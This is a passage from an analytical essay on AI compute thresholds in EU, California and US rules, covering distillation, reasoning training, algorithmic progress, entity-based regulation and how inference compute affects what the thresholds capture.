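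Suppose a student with 30 billion weights learns from 10 trillion tokens. Its own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the European line. If its teacher has a trillion weights and has to process every one of those tokens, at two operations per weight, the teacher's share is

2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

not counting what it took to train the teacher. So the student is either well below the line or twice above it, depending on whose operations count. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, which probably covers at least some forms of distillation. The Biden order did not include it. A developer who distills a rival's model through its public service can't know how many operations the rival used, and neither can an official who looks only at the student.

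Reasoning training is a second problem. The model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very hard science questions and o1 scored 77%, although the reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of the original training run. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think longer before it answered, which uses compute after training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reasoning training that used about a fifth of the compute of its original training run.

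These figures weaken Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice that regulators count only the first large training run. They gave this advice partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total of that run, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. California and the EU count later training too, which has turned out to be the better rule. But even a complete total counts every operation equally, so it will underestimate a model whose developer used most of the operations for the more productive kind of training.

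The clearest case comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a much stronger reasoner, that August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published neither figure, so Epoch AI relied on indirect evidence, such as the models' likely sizes and how much reasoning training OpenAI could have fitted in. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again.

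Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, defended thresholds because the most advanced language models were consistently those with the most training compute. If Epoch AI is right, that stopped being strictly true in 2025. But a threshold can be useful without ranking models perfectly, and one at 10^25 operations would very likely have covered both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A threshold at 10^26 is riskier, since it might have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

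### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

How quickly algorithmic progress wears down a fixed line depends on its yearly rate. If the operations needed for a given result fall by a factor r each year, then after t years a result that once took 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / r^t

Estimates of r differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) fitted a formula like the scaling law above to more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023, but allowed each weight and each token to count for more in later years. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, estimated a reduction of up to 60 times a year by comparing the training compute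 of models from different dates that had reached the same level of capability.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

If the compute needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching that result after two years takes a ninth of the original compute, and a compute threshold might stay useful for some time with occasional corrections. If the annual factor is 16, matching it after two years takes 1/256 of the original compute, and if the factor is 60, it takes 1/3,600.

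One study measures how well models predict text, a broad test that developers cannot easily game. The other compares models with equal capabilities, so it also counts gains from better data, reasoning training and distillation from stronger models, all of which help a latecomer catch up. It will overstate progress if developers have trained for the tests. The second measure is still the relevant one for an official who wants to know what someone could build below a compute threshold, because it doesn't matter to the public whether a dangerous ability came from better algorithms or from distillation.

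Still, the compute needed for a given result can't have fallen 60-fold a year for long. After three years at that rate, a single H100 running at 40% of its peak could reproduce a 10^25 FLOP result in about 32 hours, and no one has come close to training a model like GPT-4 that way. A rougher check gives a figure in between. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on key benchmarks. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the small models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's was, they took about 7 × 10^23. That is a 28-fold saving in 18 months, or about ninefold a year, though matching a model on benchmarks is easier than matching it at everything.

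One remedy would be to state the threshold in effective compute, such as 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency", much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues mention this idea but note that nobody agrees on how to calculate effective compute. If one official assumed that efficiency grows 3-fold a year and another assumed 60-fold, their adjusted thresholds would differ by a factor of 400 after two years.

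Whether the threshold should fall or rise over time depends partly on its purpose. Better algorithms make models trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable every year, which is a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. The 10^25 threshold was half of GPT-4's total but only a fiftieth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, so it should rise if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act's threshold has this latter purpose, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. They also think a threshold could rise if experience shows that the models above it are safe.

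### Models on the wrong side of the line

The European compute threshold already misses some capable models and includes some ordinary ones. The table uses published or commonly cited estimates.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Side of the 10^25 line | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Above | The leading model at its release; small models later matched it on key benchmarks |
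| Inflection-2 | 2023 | about 10^25 | Above | Behind GPT-4 at its release |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Strong for a free model in 2024, weak at competition mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | Below | Well ahead of the other three at competition mathematics |

R1-Zero's total is V3's plus another 20% for the reasoning training. It is less than half the threshold and about a tenth of the total for the largest Llama 3 model. The table shows that the threshold sorts models badly by ability, but not how badly it sorts them by risk, because skill at competition mathematics is not itself dangerous.

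The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially been reported above it, and a handful of others probably exceeded it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 worldwide in June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26 FLOP, with more added each year than the last. If so, most models above the EU threshold will be far from the most advanced. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would stay more selective, since the same paper forecasts about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run.

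The AI Act has a correction for each kind of error. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A developer above the threshold can rebut the presumption of risk, but only if its model "exceptionally" poses none, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Both corrections take officials' time for each model, which the threshold is supposed to save. Officials also have to notice a capable model below the threshold before they can designate it, and its developer has no duty to notify them.

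### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of classifying models. The law would apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to cover five to ten firms in the United States. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change too fast for rules about each one.

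This approach avoids several of the difficulties with counting operations. A company's budget includes spending on teacher and student models, failed experiments, and the models that score attempts in reasoning training, so nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. The rules could also cover things that aren't part of any model, such as how a company protects its secret algorithms or whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems.

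A spending rule could miss a company that builds something dangerous on a small budget, especially as algorithms improve. DeepSeek priced the chip time for V3's final run at under $6 million. A spending rule would do somewhat better here than that figure suggests, because it would also count research and earlier experiments. But it would entirely miss an outsider who distilled a leading model on a small budget, just as an operation threshold would miss the student. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the risks of the most advanced systems, which for now only a few rich companies can build, and they accept that rules about models and uses should keep a smaller role.

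Companies can also arrange their accounts to stay under a spending threshold, and a large firm may spend heavily on AI that poses no unusual risk. An operation count is easier to check against the chips. For the heaviest duties, California already adds a revenue test to its operation threshold. Revenue is a poorer measure than spending, because a young company can spend billions of its investors' money before it earns much. Because a company must meet both conditions, a rich one whose best model stays under 10^26 operations has none of these duties. A law that applied when either condition was met would miss fewer models but burden more companies.

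### The Commission's review

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary and can do so without a new law. The Act contains no formula for these updates, as Ansari notes, so their timing is a political decision.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of risk.

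In an outside study for the Commission's research center that followed in October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews and a threshold that adjusts over time. Ansari reports that they recommend raising it to 10^26. Heim co-wrote the study, so a leading defender of the filter also thinks the number is out of date. The study doesn't bind the Commission or represent its opinion.

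*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 put the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which is unfortunate, since those criteria would let officials correct the threshold's errors. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

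Enforcement began in August with the old threshold in place, and it appears not to have changed by December 2026. Raising it to 10^26 operations would match California's threshold and sharply reduce the number of models covered. It would also put the threshold in the range where Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a stronger model may have used less compute than a weaker one.

### Data that would settle the dispute

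Most of the argument rests on outsiders' estimates, because developers rarely publish their training totals. To find out how well a compute threshold works, officials would need to know how many operations were used at each stage of training for a large number of models, including those used for any teacher model, and how the models scored on the same tests of dangerous abilities. For each possible threshold, they could then count how many capable models released in a single year fall below it and how many harmless ones fall above it. Mixing models from different years would blur the relationship between operations and ability, because algorithms improve over time.

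If almost no model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could do what worries regulators, Heim and Koessler's filter would be working as intended, even if many models above the threshold were harmless. If many could, and if counting the operations at each training stage predicted the results no better than the total did, the case for regulating companies would be much stronger. The data would also show whether an operation of reasoning training should count for more than one of ordinary training, and a revised law could take that into account.

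Someone could measure the rate of algorithmic progress by training models with 2023 and 2026 methods on the same data, at several sizes, and comparing how many operations each set of methods needs to reach the same results. Repeating the 2026 runs with and without a teacher model would show how much of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold comes from distillation.

The Commission can now demand some of this information, but its powers are greatest over models above the compute threshold. To estimate how many capable models fall below the threshold, it would also have to test a sample of models from that group.

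## Compute spent after training

Once a model is trained, anyone with its weights can run it as fast as their own hardware allows, even if a shortage of chips slowed its training. Suppose a company trains a model for ten years on 758 H100s and then sends the weights to a partner who owns 100,000. A trillion 16-bit weights fill two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. By the next morning, the partner can run the model as fast as if it had done the training itself. Conversely, a model that a huge cluster trained in a month will run very slowly on an old PC with a disk large enough to hold the weights. The effect of a hardware limit therefore depends on which machines end up with a copy.

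The number of chips also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. A model that needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token could in principle produce 1.5 million tokens per second on 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak, enough for 30,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. On 100,000 H100s, about four million copies could run. Real services run fewer, since memory bandwidth often limits them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a similar estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can run "millions" of copies of it. If each job takes a hundred times as much reasoning, the same chips can handle only 1% as many jobs.

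### Faster answers, longer reasoning, more attempts

Someone with a trained model can use spare chips to get the same answer sooner, to let the model reason for longer, or to run more attempts at once. The table starts from one attempt that generates a million tokens at 50 tokens per second.

| Use of the hardware | Work | Longest chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 1 million tokens | 5.6 hours |
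| The same attempt on a machine twice as fast per token | 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 1 million tokens | 2.8 hours |
| Reasoning ten times as long | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 10 million tokens | 56 hours |
| Ten attempts side by side | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 1 million tokens | 5.6 hours |

Longer reasoning adds depth because each token depends on the ones before it. This lets a model solve problems that need more steps in sequence than a single pass provides. Running ten attempts in parallel takes ten times as much computation as running one, but it doesn't increase the number of steps a model can take in sequence.

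With a deadline, though, a faster machine can finish a longer chain of tokens. At twice the speed, it can finish a chain of two million in the same 5.6 hours, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason why the speed of writing tokens has become so important. Once a single chain runs as fast as it can, buying more chips of the same kind doesn't allow a longer chain in the same time.

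### What a hundred attempts are worth

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each answer has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 100 independent answers is right is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But on average only two of the 100 are right, and the user needs some way to find them. Choosing one at random brings the chance back to 2%. Choosing the most common answer works only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. When 98% of the answers are wrong, that is unlikely unless the wrong answers vary widely.

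The next table assumes a check that accepts every right answer but also lets through some wrong ones.

| Wrong answers the check lets through | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
| All | 2% |

Even with a check that catches 95% of errors, most of the accepted answers here are wrong. Running more attempts doesn't help, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

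*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organize scattered information, shows the same difficulty in practice. Combining three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points, and a majority vote raised it by 0.5. Both methods cost three times as much as a single run. Picking the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, but this required comparing them with the correct answer, so a user without that answer couldn't get the same gain.

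The formula also assumes that every attempt at every problem has the same chance of success. But a model could average 2% by always solving one problem in fifty and never solving the others, and then a hundred attempts at each problem would solve no more of them than one attempt would.

### Open problems with a reliable check

Mathematical proofs avoid the difficulty with checking, because a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI models this way on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever came first.

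A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none. Its two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. At roughly $15 an hour, the $300 budget lasts about 20 hours. All its other attempts ran out of money rather than time, so a faster machine at the same price per token would not have raised the score.

The score depends on the budget limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers priced its attempts at an older model's rates and later found that they had cost nearly twice as much as intended. After recalculating the costs, the testers removed a third solution, which had cost $405. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three.

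Further attempts used bigger budgets and different settings. Astra reportedly solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
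| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

In total, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. The chance of success clearly differs a lot between problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would happen less than once in six million sets of six if every attempt had a 7% chance. Repeated attempts helped on problems 1, 548 and 571, were unnecessary on 74 and 126, and solved none of the other 56. This doesn't show that those 56 are out of reach, because Astra would fail three times in a row about half the time on a problem it solves one time in five.

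Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the five solutions as a score, because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the task harder. An 18-page proof that an OpenAI model had found earlier took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count alone doesn't show how much of the advance came from a better model and how much from more compute per problem.

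### Raising the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of larger budgets more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could revise and resubmit their answers, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. When a run grew too long for a model to read, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

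The third column shows how many percentage points the larger budget added. The last two columns compare one long run with ten separate runs that use the same number of tokens in total.

| Test | Usual budget → budget tried, in tokens | Gain | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
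| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The last column counts the ten short runs as a success if any one of them succeeds, which assumes that somebody can identify the successful one. That is realistic for software with good tests and much less so for medical advice. On the exam questions, trying again added 25 points when the model was told whether its last answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't.

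More compute stopped helping on several tests. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and some models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On the mathematics, medical and software engineering tests, at least 92% of failed runs ended with tokens left because the model kept giving the same answer. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large.

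The results also suggest that depth becomes more valuable as models improve. Separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. However, the team used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so one or two problems could have changed that result.

The effect of larger budgets is clearest in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when testers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. These budgets include the tokens a model reads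 as well as those it writes, so the chains of reasoning are much shorter than the totals.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. The average 50-million-token run cost only about $10. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls at first but later rises, because more of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI also mentions results from METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, which suggest that gains may not stay steady at high budgets for all software tasks.

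Even in hacking, the gains don't continue forever. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no leveling-off on two simulated attacks in models released up to February 2026, and increasing the tokens used from 10 million to 100 million brought gains of up to 59%. But when McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on one of these attacks, the gains leveled off for the oldest and the newest, probably because the oldest was too weak to go further and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

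### Can inference replace training?

If extra inference makes a model more capable, a developer might train a smaller model, stay below an operation threshold and use more inference later to make up for the lost capability. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, shows how large the effect of extra inference can be. According to Ord, its final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without looking ahead. With the same weights and a search through thousands of possible continuations, it was rated 5,185, far above any person.

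Researchers have also measured how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many programs for the board game Hex and found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more search during play. Ord draws on this work and on a later survey for a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

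Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute, which is an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If each of these is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, the total is 2.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

Ansari similarly claims that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. Ansari gives no measurements for these figures, and Ord also presents his example as an illustration. The figures are supported by the slope of the trade between training and inference compute, which has been measured over limited ranges and partly in board games. Ord puts this slope between 0.5 and 1, so cutting training compute by a factor of 100 could take 100 to 10,000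 times as much inference compute. At a slope of 0.7, it would take about 720 times as much.

The slope also has to hold over the whole range, and Ord warns that many methods reach a plateau that no amount of inference can exceed. AISI's tests suggest that weaker models often plateau earlier. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off while most of the later ones kept improving. So the claim is plausible for tasks whose results can be checked well, such as programming and some kinds of hacking, and doubtful for tasks like those in HealthBench. Someone could test it by training two models with the same methods, one with a hundred times the compute of the other, and giving the smaller one increasing inference budgets on the same tasks.

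Suppose the trade does work at the rate of 0.7. Whether it saves anything then depends on how many questions people ask. The scaling law for training gives about 96 billion weights for the smaller model and a trillion for the larger one. An ordinary answer of a thousand tokens takes the larger model 2 × 10^15 FLOP. The smaller model, with 720 times its normal inference, needs

720 × 2 × 96 × 10^9 × 1,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP,

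about 70 times as much as the larger one. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training and has spent it all again after about 730 million answers. A service with a billion questions a day would get there in less than a day. A group with a thousand important tasks would spend 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP on them, a tiny fraction of what it saved. The trade is therefore a poor way to run a popular product and a good way to do a few difficult things, which is awkward for a law concerned with rare but serious misuse.

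### Proposals to count inference

The usual criticism of a threshold on training compute is that it doesn't count compute spent after training. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to stay below such a threshold, of which only heavy inference needs no further training.

Adding inference to the total in the ordinary way would change nothing. An answer that takes 10^17 FLOP adds a ten-millionth to a training total of 10^24. A threshold could instead use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, as Ord's rule of thumb does. With T for the training FLOP and m for the multiple of normal inference, Ord's weight gives

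score = log10(T) + 0.7 × log10(m)

| Training compute | Multiple of normal inference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 26.0 |
| 10^25 | 27 | 26.0 |
| 10^24 | 720 | 26.0 |
| 10^24 | 10,000 | 26.8 |

A law that applied at a score of 26 would treat the first three rows alike. Logarithms are suitable because success on many tasks rises with the logarithm of the budget. But the right weight depends on the task and would be close to zero for medical questions. The formula has no plateau, so it would give a very high score to a weak model left running for a year. Officials would also have to decide what counts as normal inference, which changes as models learn to reason longer.

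A more basic objection to counting inference compute is that the same weights would get a different score for each user. Ord points out that existing rules pick out dangerous objects, whereas a rule that counted inference would have to regulate how people use them. Heim and Koessler stress that a developer can measure training compute before release, but nobody can know then how much inference the heaviest user will buy a year later.

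*Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines two quantities. "Output compute" is all the compute that went into one answer, including the model's training, so for a large model it nearly equals training compute. The "inference compute rate" is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one. A cap on this rate would act much like a hardware threshold, because it would limit how fast a system computes but not for how long.

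Any rule that counts inference also needs someone to measure it. A cloud company can see how many tokens a customer buys, but the customer can spread the work over several accounts and providers, or run freely available weights on its own machines. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes on privacy far more than recording one training run. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use. They work if the company running the model cooperates, but none of them is adequate against a government that runs its own model. Even for training, as Ansari noted earlier in 2026, the authorities rely on the totals that developers report.

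Training can also store the gains from inference in a model's weights. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly learned to predict the results of its own search, and after many rounds its network played well without searching. If language models can improve in the same way, a developer can run an enormous amount of inference once, in private, and then copy the improved model as easily as any other file. A rule for inference during public use would not count this compute, but California's count of later training would include at least part of it.

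Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He worries that this would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut. It still seems to me the most workable of these proposals, because a developer would know before release whether the rule applied. The lower threshold could cover a great many models, so the duties at that level would have to be light. A sensible one would be to test each model at several budgets, up to a very large one, and report its performance at each, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

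### Do limits on chips matter more now?

If a model needs a lot of computing for each useful answer, its weights are worth less to someone without chips. Ord concludes that this makes weights less valuable to steal and reduces both the benefits and the dangers of publishing them. Hardware limits that cover running a model, such as the American limit on rented chips, should then matter more, because they still apply after the weights have spread.

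The limit restricts some uses more than others. A task of ten million tokens takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP at the earlier rate, so 758 H100s could complete about 13,000 such tasks a day. That is far too few for a popular service, but it would allow many attempts to break into one network. The limit makes almost no difference to a single very long task. The 758 chips could do the arithmetic for a billion tokens in about 11 minutes, but generating them one after another at 50 tokens per second would take nearly eight months, even with a million chips of the same kind.

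A limit on any one data center also constrains separate attempts less than it constrains training, because ten groups of chips in ten countries can each try the same problem and report only whether they succeeded. Ord expects the shift to inference to make it harder for governments to monitor AI by watching the largest data centers. The November rule counts linked centers together, but two centers may not count as linked just because they run copies of the same model.

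Falling costs will weaken a fixed limit on chips here as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. If that continued, the $220,000 search for Erdős proofs would cost about $2,200 three years later. Part of the fall comes from better chips, which help a company at the American limit very little. Part comes from smaller models and better software, which are available to everyone and let the same 758 chips run longer searches each year.
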